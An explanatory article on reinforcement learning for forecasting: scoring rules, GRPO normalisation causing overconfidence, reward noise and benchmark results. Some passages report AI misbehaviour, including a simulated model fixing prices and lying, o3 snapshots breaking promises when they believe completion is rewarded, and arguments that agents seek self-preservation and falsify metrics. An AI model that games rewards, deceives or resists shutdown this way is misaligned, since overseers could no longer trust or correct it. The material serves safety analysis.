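# Reinforcement learning on forecasting accuracy: does it produce a predictor or an agent?

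## Predictors, agents and the proposal that lies between them

Reinforcement learning on forecasting accuracy trains language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to estimate the probability of real events. The model receives a question ("Will this company's sales rise next quarter?"), reasons about the evidence it has, and answers with a probability. Once the quarter is over, a formula scores that probability against what happened. Training then makes the kinds of answer that score better more likely. Supporters hope the method will produce forecasters better than any human. They also think it is safer than most ways of making AI systems more capable, because they believe the score rewards being right about events and gives a model no reason to prefer one event to another.

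### From predicting text to earning reward

A language model starts out as a predictor of text. In pretraining, developers train a neural network on a vast collection of books, web pages and computer code, adjusting it to give a higher probability to the token (a word or piece of a word) that comes next. Lambert (2026), in *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training*, puts the usual amount of text at 5 to 50 trillion tokens or more. The result is a base model, which continues whatever text a user supplies. Given the opening "The president of the United States in 2006 was", one base model in Lambert's lecture gives George W. Bush, then adds the governor of Florida and a senator from Arizona. Pretraining only trains the model to continue text plausibly, and a list of office-holders is a plausible continuation.

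Predicting text well requires more than knowing grammar. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) notes that continuing a worked solution to 347 × 28 requires long multiplication. Continuing a story about two colleagues competing for the same job requires some model of ambition and deceit. A good base model can therefore represent people who scheme, though the usual view is that it does not scheme itself.

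*The Case for Scientist AI*, from LawZero, a research organisation whose scientific director is Yoshua Bengio, points out that a language model's raw probabilities describe which tokens are likely to come next, and that a claim can be a likely continuation without being likely to be true. For example, a base model given the first half of a press release about next quarter's sales will tend to finish it cheerfully, because press releases are usually cheerful.

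Reinforcement learning comes after pretraining and trains the model on its own attempts. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) lists a base model, a reward function and a set of prompts as the three components required. A policy is the rule a system uses to pick its next action in a given situation. For a language model, the policy is the model itself, and each action is a token. A rollout is one complete attempt at a question, from the prompt through any written reasoning to the final answer. The reward is a single number, which *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) defines as indicating how desirable an action or state is.

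In each round of training the model produces several rollouts and the reward function scores them. An update to the network then raises the probability of the choices in the high-scoring rollouts and lowers the probability of those in the low-scoring ones. In the version that Lambert sets out for training on human preferences, developers look for the policy π that maximises

J(π) = E[r(x, y)] − β · D_KL(π ‖ π_ref)

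Here x is a prompt, y is the model's response, r(x, y) is its reward, and E is the average over prompts and responses. The second term penalizes the policy for moving away from a reference model, usually the one that training started with. D_KL measures how far the policy has moved, and β sets how large the penalty is.

Developers get r in different ways. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, and developers train a second model to predict which answer people would prefer. In mathematics and programming, r can come more directly from a program that checks the final number or runs the code against tests. Forecasts can also be checked, but only once the outcome is known. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (Levy, 2026) applies Group Relative Policy Optimization, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, to forecasting questions.

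### One company, two models

Suppose a company trains two language models, one rewarded when the company's sales rise and the other when it forecasts those sales accurately. Both need to learn about customers, competitors and the season, and halfway through training they might have learned much the same things.

If sales fall, the first model earns nothing, however well it understood the market. The second does well if it put the chance of a rise at 10%. It would have done equally well if it had put the chance at 90% and sales had risen, provided that the scoring formula treats the two outcomes alike. The formulas in use are proper scoring rules, under which a forecaster with no influence on the event expects its best score from reporting its honest probability. The first reward therefore ranks outcomes, while the second ranks forecasts by how well they fit the outcome that occurs.

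A predictor reports what it expects to happen and does not choose its reports for their effects, whereas an agent chooses its outputs or actions for the outcomes they bring about. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) draw nearly the same distinction in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, and stress that a predictor may model the plans and deceptions of agents without becoming an agent itself. For example, a forecast that a firm will lie to its customers is a claim about the firm's behaviour. A predictor may even forecast the effects of its own answers.

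Agency also comes in degrees. In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026) break it into affordances (the actions open to a system), goal-directedness and intelligence. They count a system as goal-directed if it prefers one outcome to another, all else being equal. A chess engine qualifies because it prefers winning. A classifier that learns from an even-handed accuracy measure has no such preference, but it would gain one if its designers artificially gave double weight to one class. By the same test, a forecasting reward that counted rising sales double would already favour one outcome, even though every point still came from forecasting.

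Agents raise safety concerns because of the steps they have reason to take towards their goals. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, argue that almost any goal makes certain subgoals useful, including self-preservation and control over the environment. A capable system that pursues higher sales has reason to seek a bigger budget and to avoid being switched off. It may also have reason to falsify the sales figure if that is easier than selling more. Marks and colleagues report a milder case from a simulation in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 ran a business with instructions to maximise profits. The model colluded with other sellers to fix prices and lied in negotiations.

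A predictor in the strict sense needs none of this, but people can still supply the goal themselves. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge in the 2025 paper that a user can turn a non-agentic system into an agent by asking it how to reach a goal, acting on the answer, feeding back the result and asking again. The company's managers could put fifty marketing plans to the forecasting model and carry out whichever has the best forecast. This danger of misuse is different from the danger that training itself will produce a model with its own goals.

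### The suspicion about reinforcement learning

Many people who worry about that second danger think reinforcement learning is its most likely source. *AGI with RL is Bad News for Safety*, a forum essay from late 2024, argues that plain language models imitate human text one token at a time, so nothing in their training rewards planning ahead. Reinforcement learning rewards final results, and strategy helps a model achieve them. It also removes the pull toward human-level performance, because the model is rewarded for solving the problem whether or not a person would have solved it that way.

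A commenter on the essay objected that the laboratories were using reinforcement learning to get correct answers to questions, not to accomplish something in the world. The essay's author partly agreed, and ranked training on real-world results as far more dangerous than training on hard mathematics, with plain language modelling the safest of the three. But the author maintained that difficult problems may reward complex strategic thinking even when the answer is only a number. The commenter's objection matters a good deal for forecasting, because forecasting at first seems to be about giving correct answers.

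Reinforcement learning can create goal-directed behaviour from nothing. Marks and colleagues cite networks that started from random weights and reached superhuman play at chess and Go without learning from human games. Language models are pretrained first, and how much their later training adds is in dispute. On one view, the elicitation view, it mostly draws out abilities and characters that pretraining had already put there. The experiments that Marks and colleagues review give mixed evidence. In one, models struggled to learn encryption schemes that were rare in their pretraining data, but in another, small models seemed to acquire real skill at chess puzzles from scratch. Marks and colleagues expect the elicitation view to weaken as developers scale up this later training.

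*How does Reinforcement Learning Affect Models*, a forum post from April 2026, goes further and argues that strong reinforcement learning pushes models toward alien, optimiser-like strategies. Its main evidence is that written reasoning becomes harder for people to read under heavy training. This evidence seems thin, because reasoning can become private shorthand without any goal behind it.

The kind of task matters at least as much as the amount of training. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) describes a shift from tuning models on fixed sets of human preferences to training them in changing environments where they browse the web and use tools. Rewards for finishing long jobs in such environments resemble the reward for higher sales. Human feedback resembles it too, though less obviously. Bengio and colleagues (in the 2026 paper) point out that human feedback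 rewards outputs for their effects on the people judging them, and a judge's approval is an outcome that a model can obtain by flattery. Their own design, Scientist AI, excludes reinforcement learning whose reward induces a preference about the future state of the world. As worded, this criterion concerns what the reward depends on, so it does not exclude an algorithm merely because it samples attempts and reinforces the good ones.

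Asking a base model for forecasts, without reinforcement learning, may not bring out all its ability. Marks and colleagues note that a base model able to write good code will often write mediocre code, because mediocre code is common in its training data and therefore probable. Forecasts should suffer in the same way. Most published predictions about a company's sales come from people with average judgement or something to sell, and a faithful imitator reproduces them. Lambert holds that base models contain far more latent ability than early post-training methods exposed. Giving up reinforcement learning would also mean giving up the performance gains he describes. These grow with the logarithm of the computation spent on that training, so each further gain of the same size takes several times as much computation as the last.

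### A reward for being right

The proposal to train on forecasting is meant to keep the gains without giving the system a stake in outcomes. Its supporters want reinforcement learning to be more general. Pretraining covered nearly everything people write about, whereas reinforcement learning has worked best on self-contained tasks with quick checks, chiefly mathematics and code. Forecasting questions can be about almost anything, and most eventually have an answer. A system that forecast far better than people could also improve decisions of all kinds, since choosing well depends heavily on knowing what each choice would lead to.

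The safety argument builds on this. Supporters say developers have lacked a reward for truth. Developers could train a model to repeat what experts currently believe or to give the answers users like, but either target leaves little room for the model to be right when the experts or users are wrong. Events supply the missing reward, because a model can be trained to predict what experts will have concluded some years later, or whether a person who followed its advice will later be glad of it.

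A superhuman forecaster built this way would take in questions and return probabilities. Supporters think this would be enough to solve most of humanity's problems, perhaps more slowly than a system that acted on the world directly, but with less risk of killing everyone. They add that the forecaster would still need to be air-gapped, meaning cut off from any network through which it could act. It could read whatever material its operators provided, and its only effect on the world would be its final answer.

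This puts the proposal between two better-known positions. Most AI companies use reinforcement learning to train systems that carry out tasks. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Bengio describes the predictor central to his own design as "not trained by reinforcement learning". Forecasting training uses the companies' method but is meant to produce something close to Bengio's predictor.

The air gap closes every channel except the reported probability, but people act on probabilities. If the company's distributors see a gloomy forecast and cut their orders, they help make the forecast come true, and it still scores well. The supporters' case therefore depends first on whether the training reward really gives the model no incentive to influence what happens in the world.

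Even a perfectly indifferent reward acts only on behaviour. This matters because, as *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* explains, training strengthens whatever internal patterns lead to rewarded behaviour, and quite different motivations can lead to the same behaviour. One model might forecast sales accurately because it has learned to report what it expects, and another because it pursues high scores. Their records would look the same on questions where honest reporting is the only way to score well.

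Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to tell such cases apart. They took snapshots from a training run of OpenAI's o3 model that had included no safety training. They further trained two copies of each snapshot on invented documents, so that one would believe its grader rewarded finishing the task and the other would believe it rewarded honesty. Then they gave both copies a coding job that could be finished only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. With an early snapshot, the copy trained to believe that finishing was rewarded broke the promise 40% of the time, compared with 24% for the other copy. With a late snapshot, the figures were 87% and 9%, so the model's honesty had come to depend heavily on what it believed the grader rewarded.

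The tests covered coding and honesty, and the strength of the trend varied between evaluations, so they do not establish that forecasting training has the same effect. But they do make it unsafe to infer a model's aims from its reward, which raises a second question. If the reward does not favor any outcome in the world over another, will the trained model also have no preference among outcomes?

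## How a forecast is turned into a reward

A proper scoring rule computes a reward from the model's probability and the outcome. The training algorithm then rescales the rewards before updating the network, and one common rescaling method removes the incentive to report honest probabilities.

### From a question to an update

Thinking Machines' *Forecasting with RL*, a recipe from an AI company that sells access to training tools, runs the whole process on a small scale. One of its questions is whether Real Madrid would beat Paris Saint-Germain in a football match in July 2025. The prompt contains the date, the name of the match, six summaries of background material available at the time, the rule for settling the question and the closing time. It leaves out the market price and the result. The model must answer with the probability that Real Madrid will win.

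The recipe's default model, Qwen3.8-27B, writes about 600 tokens for each forecast, nearly all of them reasoning, and ends with a probability p. It does this 32 times for the same question, and the rollouts reach different values of p because the model picks its tokens partly at random. A program extracts p from each rollout and looks up the outcome y, which is 1 if Real Madrid won and 0 if not. Real Madrid did not win, so y = 0. Each rollout's reward is 1 − (p − y)².

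Suppose a group of four rollouts gave probabilities of 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 for an event that did not happen. Their rewards are 0.96, 0.91, 0.84 and 0.75. If training reinforced each rollout in proportion to its reward, it would make all four more likely, including the worst. The usual method therefore first subtracts the group's average reward, called the group-relative baseline, which is 0.865 here. The differences are the rollouts' advantages: +0.095, +0.045, −0.025 and −0.115. The update makes each rollout more or less likely in proportion to its advantage. If a surprising result gives every rollout the same low reward, all the advantages are zero and the question contributes nothing to the update.

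Every token in a rollout receives the same advantage, so the credit given to the reasoning depends only on the final forecast. A rollout that reached 0.2 by confusing the two teams is rewarded as much as one that reached 0.2 by weighing their form. Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, use a similar arrangement, in which a separate resolver settles each question from later news articles without seeing the model's forecast or reasoning.

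The Thinking Machines recipe applies this process to 16 questions per step for 128 steps, which makes two passes over 1,024 questions. The average reward on later events rose from 0.800 to 0.829. This gain is larger than it looks, because answering 0.5 to every question already earns 0.750.

### Why an honest probability scores best

The quantity (p − y)² is the Brier score, a penalty between 0 and 1. Developers use its negative as the reward, or subtract it from 1 as in the football example. Both give the same update, because subtracting the baseline removes any constant added to the reward.

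Suppose the event has probability q and the forecaster cannot affect it. With probability q the event happens and the penalty is (1 − p)². With probability 1 − q it does not, and the penalty is p². The expected penalty is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The last term does not contain p, so no forecast can reduce it. The term before it is zero when p = q and positive otherwise. If q = 0.7, a forecast of 0.7 has an expected penalty of 0.21 and a forecast of 0.9 has one of 0.25. The honest forecast is better by 0.04, which is the square of the distance between 0.7 and 0.9.

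A rule with this property is strictly proper. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaBet*, give the general definition for questions with any number of possible answers. A score S, where higher is better, is strictly proper if for every true distribution q and every report p

E[S(q, Y)] ≥ E[S(p, Y)]

with Y drawn from q, and with equality only when p = q. They also spell out what the "true" probability means here: it is the best probability anyone could give on the evidence the model has. Someone who knew Real Madrid's team sheet might put the chance of a win elsewhere, but a model that has read only six summaries still maximises its expected score by reporting what those summaries support. The proof keeps q fixed while p varies, an assumption that fails when the forecast itself changes the chance of the event.

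The other common rule is the log score, which is ln p if the event happens and ln(1 − p) if it does not. It is at most 0, and higher is better. The expected score is q ln p + (1 − q) ln(1 − p), whose slope is zero only at p = q, so this rule is strictly proper too. With natural logarithms, the score is measured in nats. A forecaster who scores one nat higher than another put about 2.7 times as much probability on what happened. With q = 0.7, the honest forecast has an expected score of −0.61 nats, and a forecast of 0.9 has an expected score of −0.76.

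The two rules differ most when a near-certain forecast turns out wrong. If a forecaster says 0.9 and the event doesn't happen, the Brier penalty is 0.81 and the log score is −2.3. If the forecaster says 0.999, the Brier penalty is still just under 1, but the log score falls to −6.9, and at a forecast of exactly 1 the log score is minus infinity. Turtel and colleagues therefore limit all probabilities to between 0.001 and 0.999. As Ye and colleagues note, a log score limited in this way is no longer exactly proper, though the error affects only extreme forecasts.

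*Training LLMs to Predict World Events*, a March 2026 guest post for Thinking Machines by the AI forecasting company Mantic, describes training the open model gpt-oss-120b on about 10,000 questions of the form "Will this happen before that date?". Training was more stable with the Brier score than with the log score. Mantic tentatively attributes this to the Brier score being bounded, so that a single confident miss cannot produce an enormous update. Mantic also found that groups of eight rollouts were enough. The model learns nothing from a group in which all rollouts get the same reward, but with the Brier score even two rollouts almost never tie, because any change in p changes the reward for a given outcome.

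The Brier score's advantage looks smaller in the experiment by Turtel and colleagues, published in August 2026. They trained the same model five times on 7,076 questions, changing only the scoring rule, and tested each version on 965 other questions. All five rules were strictly proper.

| Reward used in training | Brier score (lower is better) | Log score (higher is better) | Calibration error (lower is better) |
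|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.186 | −0.559 | 0.110 |
| Brier | 0.165 | −0.519 | 0.057 |
| Log | 0.165 | −0.513 | 0.043 |
| Beta(8,8) | 0.173 | −0.554 | 0.095 |

Calibration error is the average gap between stated probabilities and observed frequencies after the forecasts are sorted into ten bins. The Brier and log rules finished with almost the same results, and when Turtel and colleagues repeated those two conditions with different random seeds, the small differences in overall performance were not consistent. Beta(8,8), a rule that concentrates its incentives on forecasts near 50%, did clearly worse on calibration. A proper rule gives the true probability the best expected score, but a training run of 200 steps may stop well short of that forecast, and the shape of the rule affects how close the model gets.

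### How dividing by the spread rewards overconfidence

Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, is the algorithm from which many forecasting studies start. It subtracts the group's mean reward μ and then divides by the group's standard deviation σ, a measure of how widely the rewards are spread:

A = (r − μ) / σ

The division stops questions with widely scattered rewards from dominating the update. It can change which answer is best on a forecasting question, though not on an arithmetic problem with one right answer.

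Take a group of two rollouts, one forecasting 0.7 and the other 0.9, on an event whose true probability is 0.7.

| | Event happens (70%) | Event does not happen (30%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier penalty of the 0.7 forecast | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.21 |
| Brier penalty of the 0.9 forecast | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.25 |
| Advantage of the 0.9 forecast, undivided | +0.04 | −0.16 | −0.02 |
| Advantage of the 0.9 forecast, divided by σ | +1 | −1 | +0.4 |

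Without the division, the 0.9 forecast has an average advantage of −0.02 and the 0.7 forecast has +0.02. The gap of 0.04 matches the proof, and training favours the honest forecast. With the division, the better of the two rollouts always gets +1 and the worse gets −1. The 0.9 forecast scores better 70% of the time, so its average advantage is +0.4 and training favours it. The large loss that should deter overconfidence now counts no more than the small win. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) describes the same loss of information in a related task: when a group contains only two distinct rewards, increasing the penalty for a wrong answer does not make its standardised advantage more negative.

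Training would not stop at 0.9 either. In a group of two, the higher forecast wins whenever the event happens, whatever the two numbers are. Training therefore keeps pushing the forecast all the way to 1 for any event that is more likely than not.

Bereket and Leskovec (2025) observed this in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*. They invented 10,000 yes-or-no questions in 20 categories, each with its own hidden rate of "yes", and trained a tiny model that could answer only with a probability between 0.01 and 0.99. The reward was the log score. Standard GRPO drove the forecast to 0.99 in every category with a rate above one half and to 0.01 in every category with a rate below it. Removing the division cut the calibration error from 0.239 to 0.002. They then trained a language model, Qwen3-4B, on results from laboratory experiments to predict whether suppressing a given gene would strongly change a cell's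 behaviour. The calibration error was 0.29 with the division and 0.04 without it. In both experiments, the share of correct yes-or-no calls barely changed, so a developer who checked only accuracy would have missed the problem.

Larger groups do not escape the bias. Let σ₁ be the spread of rewards in the group when the event happens and σ₀ the spread when it does not. Ye and colleagues show that, with large groups, dividing by the standard deviation makes training behave as if the true probability were

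q̃ = (q/σ₁) / (q/σ₁ + (1 − q)/σ₀)

leaving out a small constant that prevents division by zero. If q = 0.7 and the model's forecasts are split evenly between 0.7 and 0.9, then σ₁ is 0.04 and σ₀ is 0.16, which makes q̃ about 0.90. Suppose the model moves towards this target and its forecasts are now split between 0.85 and 0.95. The same calculation gives a target of about 0.95. The closer the model gets, the further the target moves, which is the feedback loop that Bereket and Leskovec identify in their own analysis. With three or more possible answers, the distortion can also flatten the forecast or shift probability from one answer to another, depending on the spreads.

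Subtracting the mean avoids this problem because it takes the same amount from every rollout's reward and so preserves the gaps between them. Each rollout's own reward is part of the mean, so for a group of G rollouts the average update is multiplied by 1 − 1/G, but its direction stays the same. Mantic's first model and the five-rule experiment both kept the mean subtraction and dropped the division. Turtel and colleagues also dropped the usual penalty for moving away from the reference model, because it makes training trade forecast quality against closeness to that model.

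*Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (Turtel, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper from the same research group, compared several algorithms on questions from Polymarket, a site where people bet on events. A 14-billion-parameter model trained with standard GRPO put 39.3% of its forecasts below 10% or above 90%. Asked whether Donald Trump would say "Ukraine" at least 20 times at a press event, it reasoned that this was very unlikely and gave a probability of 0.000. Without the division, the share of extreme forecasts fell to 7.9%.

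The same study tested ReMax, an algorithm that also leaves out the division. The study's version uses a learned estimate of the expected reward as the baseline, instead of the group's average. If the estimate for a question is −0.2, a forecast that earns −0.1 has an advantage of +0.1, regardless of what the other rollouts earn.

Removing the division sometimes made the modified GRPO model switch between English and Chinese in the middle of a sentence or produce fragments of nonsense. For a larger run, the researchers added penalties for foreign-language text, gibberish and missing explanations, and a possible bonus for the quality of the explanation. These terms may be necessary, but the proof of properness does not cover them. A bonus for a good explanation rewards the model for satisfying a judge, as human feedback does, even if the bonus is small.

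### The noise in a single outcome

Dropping the division makes the average update point in the right direction, but individual updates often point in the wrong one. In the two-rollout example, the overconfident forecast still scores better on 70% of questions. The honest forecast scores better by 0.04 on average, but the gap on a single question has a standard deviation of about 0.18, so the average lead reaches twice its standard error only after roughly 80 such questions. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) notes that a forecast of 0.7 "is calibrated only in aggregate".

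People disagree about how serious this is. *we should be scaling rl on forecasting*, a forum essay from 2026, calls it a solved problem. The essay compares forecasting with pretraining, where a model sometimes predicts the next word very well but is penalized because the writer made a typo. Developers start with large updates and shrink them as training goes on, letting the errors average out. The comparison is fair for the direction of the updates, but pretraining averages over trillions of tokens, whereas most published forecasting runs have used between a thousand and a hundred thousand questions.

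Mantic takes the noise more seriously. Its second guest post for Thinking Machines, *Training a Scalable Forecasting Agent* (November 2026), illustrates the problem with a simulation. Mantic drew 250 outcomes from a known distribution and scored two forecasts on each, one that matched the distribution and one that was overconfident. The overconfident forecast had the higher log score 60% of the time, but its wins were small and its losses were severe. On average, the calibrated forecast scored 1.16 nats higher, which means it put about three times as much probability on what happened (in the geometric mean).

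To reduce the noise when training its newer forecasting agent, Mantic mixes two rewards. One is the log score on the actual outcome. The other is an expected log score under a reference forecast, which Mantic obtains by running several leading models on the same question. For a yes-or-no event to which the reference gives probability r, the second reward is

r ln p + (1 − r) ln(1 − p)

This number does not depend on what happened, so luck cannot affect it, but how useful it is depends on how good the reference is. Suppose the true probability is 0.7, the reference is 0.6 and the two rewards have equal weight. The model then maximises its expected reward by reporting 0.65. Mixing the rewards halves the influence of chance but moves the model's best report halfway from the true probability to the reference. Rewarding agreement with market prices involves a similar trade-off between noise and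 bias. It also gives up some of the independence from current opinion that made events attractive as a source of reward.

Singh, Reddy and Chopra (2026), in *Verifiable Rewards for Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasting*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model to estimate, at each point in an American football game, the probability that the team with the ball would win. When they rewarded it with the Brier score on the game's actual result, its calibration got worse. They give two reasons. The result is a single draw from the probability that the model is supposed to estimate, so each update pulls the model towards whatever happened. And when the model reasoned in words before answering, optimising the final number made the reasoning incoherent.

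To fix this, they replaced the result with a win rate calculated from past games in similar situations. If teams in that position had won 62% of the time, the target was 0.62 whether or not this team won. They also avoided training the reasoning, either by having the model answer directly, without reasoning first, or by applying the update only to the answer tokens. Trained this way, the model that answered directly was as well calibrated as the betting market.

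A simple table of past results reached the same Brier score, which makes the result less impressive. The method also requires many comparable cases. Football has thousands of third downs, but there is no long record of similar situations from which to calculate the chance of a particular ceasefire. Mantic's first model and the models in both of Turtel's studies did improve on news and market questions with rewards from single outcomes, so the failure is not universal.

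### Scoring answers in words

A yes-or-no question already states the possible outcome, so the model only has to give its probability. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) presents OpenForecaster, a model designed to come up with the possible outcomes as well. One question asks who will be confirmed as prime minister of Ukraine by 17 July 2025. The model replies with a name and a probability p that the name is right. A second language model compares the name with the true answer, Yulia Svyrydenko, and accepts different spellings or forms of the same name.

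To score the reply, Chandak and colleagues adapt the version of the Brier score for several possible answers, which adds up the squared errors over all of them. They treat the model as giving p to the name it chose and zero to every other name. After they add 1 to make the scale more convenient, the score is

1 − (1 − p)² if the name is right, and −p² if it is wrong

A probability of zero therefore scores zero whether the name is right or wrong, and a confident wrong answer scores close to −1. If the chosen name has probability q of being right and the model reports p, the expected score is q² − (p − q)². The best probability to report is again q, which gives an expected score of q². The model therefore also gains by choosing the likeliest name it can generate. Unlike in the yes-or-no case, the reward favors some claims over others, but only according to how likely they are to be true.

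On hard questions, this score gives a model little reason to guess. A name with a 10% chance of being right earns only 0.01 on average, even if the model reports exactly 10%. A model trained on this score alone answered "Unknown" with almost no confidence in about 40% of samples. Chandak and colleagues then added one point for a correct name, which raised the average reward for the same guess to 0.11. The share of "Unknown" answers fell to about 4%. The extra point does not depend on p, so the best probability to report is still q. Rewarding correctness alone made the model's probabilities so poor that it scored worse than if it had always reported zero.

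Replacing the Brier score with the log score would be risky here. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), drawing on work by Damani and colleagues at MIT, notes that a model could escape the penalty for bad probabilities by giving a deliberately wrong answer with almost no confidence. Suppose a model earns one point for a correct answer plus the log score of its stated probability. An answer with a 50% chance of being right, reported as 50%, has an expected reward of 0.5 − 0.69, or −0.19. A deliberately wrong answer with a stated probability of zero earns exactly 0. Under the Brier version, the expected reward for honestly reported probabilities is never below zero, so a model gains nothing by being wrong on purpose.

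Free-text scoring also makes the reward depend on the model that compares the answers. Chandak and colleagues used a small model, Qwen3-4B, during training. It agreed with a larger model on about 97% of answers, and when they checked the grading manually, it was correct at least 95% of the time. They used the larger model for the final evaluation, in case training had taught OpenForecaster to exploit the smaller one's mistakes.

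## Models trained on questions whose answers are already known

Archive training is reinforcement learning on resolved questions (those whose answers are now known), with all information from after the forecast date hidden from the model. It is possible because a language model's knowledge stops at the date of its newest training text. If that text ends in mid-2024, it doesn't include the result of an election in November 2024. A developer working in 2026 can ask the model to forecast that result and score the forecast immediately, whereas waiting for new events would take weeks or months per question.

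In the simplest experiments, the developer collects the evidence and the model cannot look for more. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* grades forecasting systems by how agentic they are, based on the range of actions they can take and how much each step depends on the results of earlier steps. A model that can only read one prompt and answer it is at the bottom of this scale. Such a model is also close to the predictor that supporters of forecasting training have in mind, so it matters how accurate it can become.

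### Gains on yes-or-no questions

In their 2025 study of training algorithms, Turtel and colleagues started from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, an open model with 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network). They collected 10,000 questions from Polymarket and picked a random forecast date for each, between its opening and scheduled close. For each question, they gave the model news headlines from before the forecast date. They trained it on the questions only once, in chronological order, because repeated passes made it memorise results. For a second experiment, they added 100,000 questions that a language model had generated from sources such as news articles.

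The test consisted of 1,265 Polymarket questions, such as whether Apple would launch an iPhone SE on 19 February. Every forecast date in the test came after the last training question had resolved.

| Forecaster | Brier score (lower is better) | Calibration error (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Original 14-billion-parameter model | 0.215 | 0.089 |
| Trained model, seven runs combined | 0.190 | 0.062 |
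| OpenAI's o1 | 0.202 | 0.093 |
| Polymarket price | 0.151 | 0.043 |

Training closed about two-fifths of the gap between the original model and the market. The trained model beat o1 by a small but statistically significant margin, though o1 was a leading reasoning model of the time and probably 10 to 100 times larger. The version trained on 10,000 questions had scored 0.199. Adding the generated questions and combining seven forecasts brought the score to 0.190, so it is hard to say how much the extra questions contributed.

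The market was much more accurate overall, but the model's forecasts contained some information that prices did not reflect. Turtel and colleagues simulated buying one share on every question, on whichever side the model's forecast implied was underpriced, and added a cent to each price for costs. The trained model made a profit of $52 on an outlay of $433, while o1 made $39. Almost all of the trained model's profit came from questions that the market priced between 40% and 60%, where its bets won 11.8 percentage points more often than the prices implied. On questions with more extreme prices, betting against the market worked no better than chance.

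The improvement looks larger in a later study from the same group. In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-32B on 5,120 questions that a language model had written from news reports, with forecast dates between July 2024 and January 2025. The model's evidence was news published before each forecast date. They tested it on 500 questions generated the same way and 293 written by people for Metaculus, a forecasting website, all from February 2025 onwards.

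On the Metaculus questions, training improved the model's Brier score from 0.247 to 0.179 and reduced its calibration error from 0.218 to 0.104. Qwen3-235B, a model from the same family with seven times as many parameters but without this training, had a Brier score of 0.211. On the generated questions, the trained model improved from 0.243 to 0.198, while the larger model scored 0.226. Asking the original model seven times and taking the median barely helped on Metaculus and made the score slightly worse on the generated questions, so the gains from training did not come from averaging out noise.

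However, the original model's score was hardly better than the 0.250 that comes from answering 50% to every question. Much of the problem was poor calibration, which can be fixed without knowing anything more about the events. If a group of forecasts averages 0.2 too high, subtracting 0.2 from each lowers the group's Brier score by 0.04, the square of the gap, so an average gap of 0.218 adds at least 0.047 to the score. With hindsight, a simple correction would therefore have brought the original model to 0.200 or better on the Metaculus questions, ahead of the uncorrected larger model. Training may mostly have improved the model's calibration. The study also included no comparison with human forecasts or market prices.

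Mantic began with a stronger model, OpenAI's open gpt-oss-120b, and gave it better evidence. Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events* describes how Mantic's research agents first gathered material on each of about 10,000 generated questions. For a question about whether the United States would attack Venezuela before 2026, they would look for reports of a military build-up, statements by President Trump and the state of Venezuela's economy. Mantic stored the results as fixed prompts, so the model did no research during training. The model described several scenarios for each question and gave each scenario a distribution of dates on which the event might happen. Software then combined these into the probability that the event would happen before the deadline.

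Mantic tested the model on questions from a Metaculus tournament for AI forecasters held in the second quarter of 2025. The tournament rescales the log score so that always answering 50% earns 0 and perfect foresight earns 100. Training raised the model's score from 38.6 to 45.8, slightly above Gemini 3 Pro and the other frontier models (the most capable general models at the time) in the comparison. The geometric mean of the probabilities it gave to the actual outcomes rose from about 65% to 69%. Answering every question with 18.8%, the share of "yes" results in the previous tournament, would have earned 22.3.

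The trained model also made different mistakes from the frontier models. The best combination of five forecasts on these questions used two from the trained model and one each from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro made such similar forecasts that combining them helped little. The trained model would have added less to the combination if it had only learned to forecast like the larger models.

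Mantic's design calls for caution because its training questions run to December 2025, well past the tournament, and research for an autumn question could mention how a spring event had turned out. The risk may be small in practice. Levy did not separate training and test questions by date in an Oxford thesis on forecasting and regrets the omission, but reports that it has not affected results in later work.

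These scores cannot be ranked against one another because the test questions differ in difficulty. A Brier score of 0.190 on Polymarket might reflect more skill than 0.179 on Metaculus. The general models in the comparisons are also out of date. In all three experiments, though, training on a few thousand resolved questions was enough to bring an open model level with, or past, much larger ones. The training also took fairly little compute. In the 2025 study, Turtel and colleagues used eight graphics processors for about three days.

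### What carried over to other tasks

Supporters want forecasting to be a general training task, so training should improve models on more than the kind of question it uses. The most evidence on this comes from OpenForecaster, which names an outcome as well as giving its probability. Chandak and colleagues built it from Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters. They took about 248,000 articles from five news outlets, including Forbes, CNN and the Hindustan Times, and had a language model write up to three questions about each. A second model rejected unclear questions and removed hints that gave away the answer. Only 7% of the questions passed, or 52,183, and the researchers added 2,000 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus.

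The evidence was up to five passages from a stored news archive, all published at least a month before the question resolved. The main test had 302 questions from May to August 2025, written from the reporting of five other outlets and filtered by hand. OpenForecaster had a better Brier score than gpt-oss-120b, a model 15 times its size. It named the right outcome more often than Qwen3-235B but a little less often than some other large models. On 86 questions from FutureX, an outside benchmark, it had the highest accuracy of any model tested. It did less well on 449 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, where it beat the much larger DeepSeek-R1 but was far behind gpt-oss-120b.

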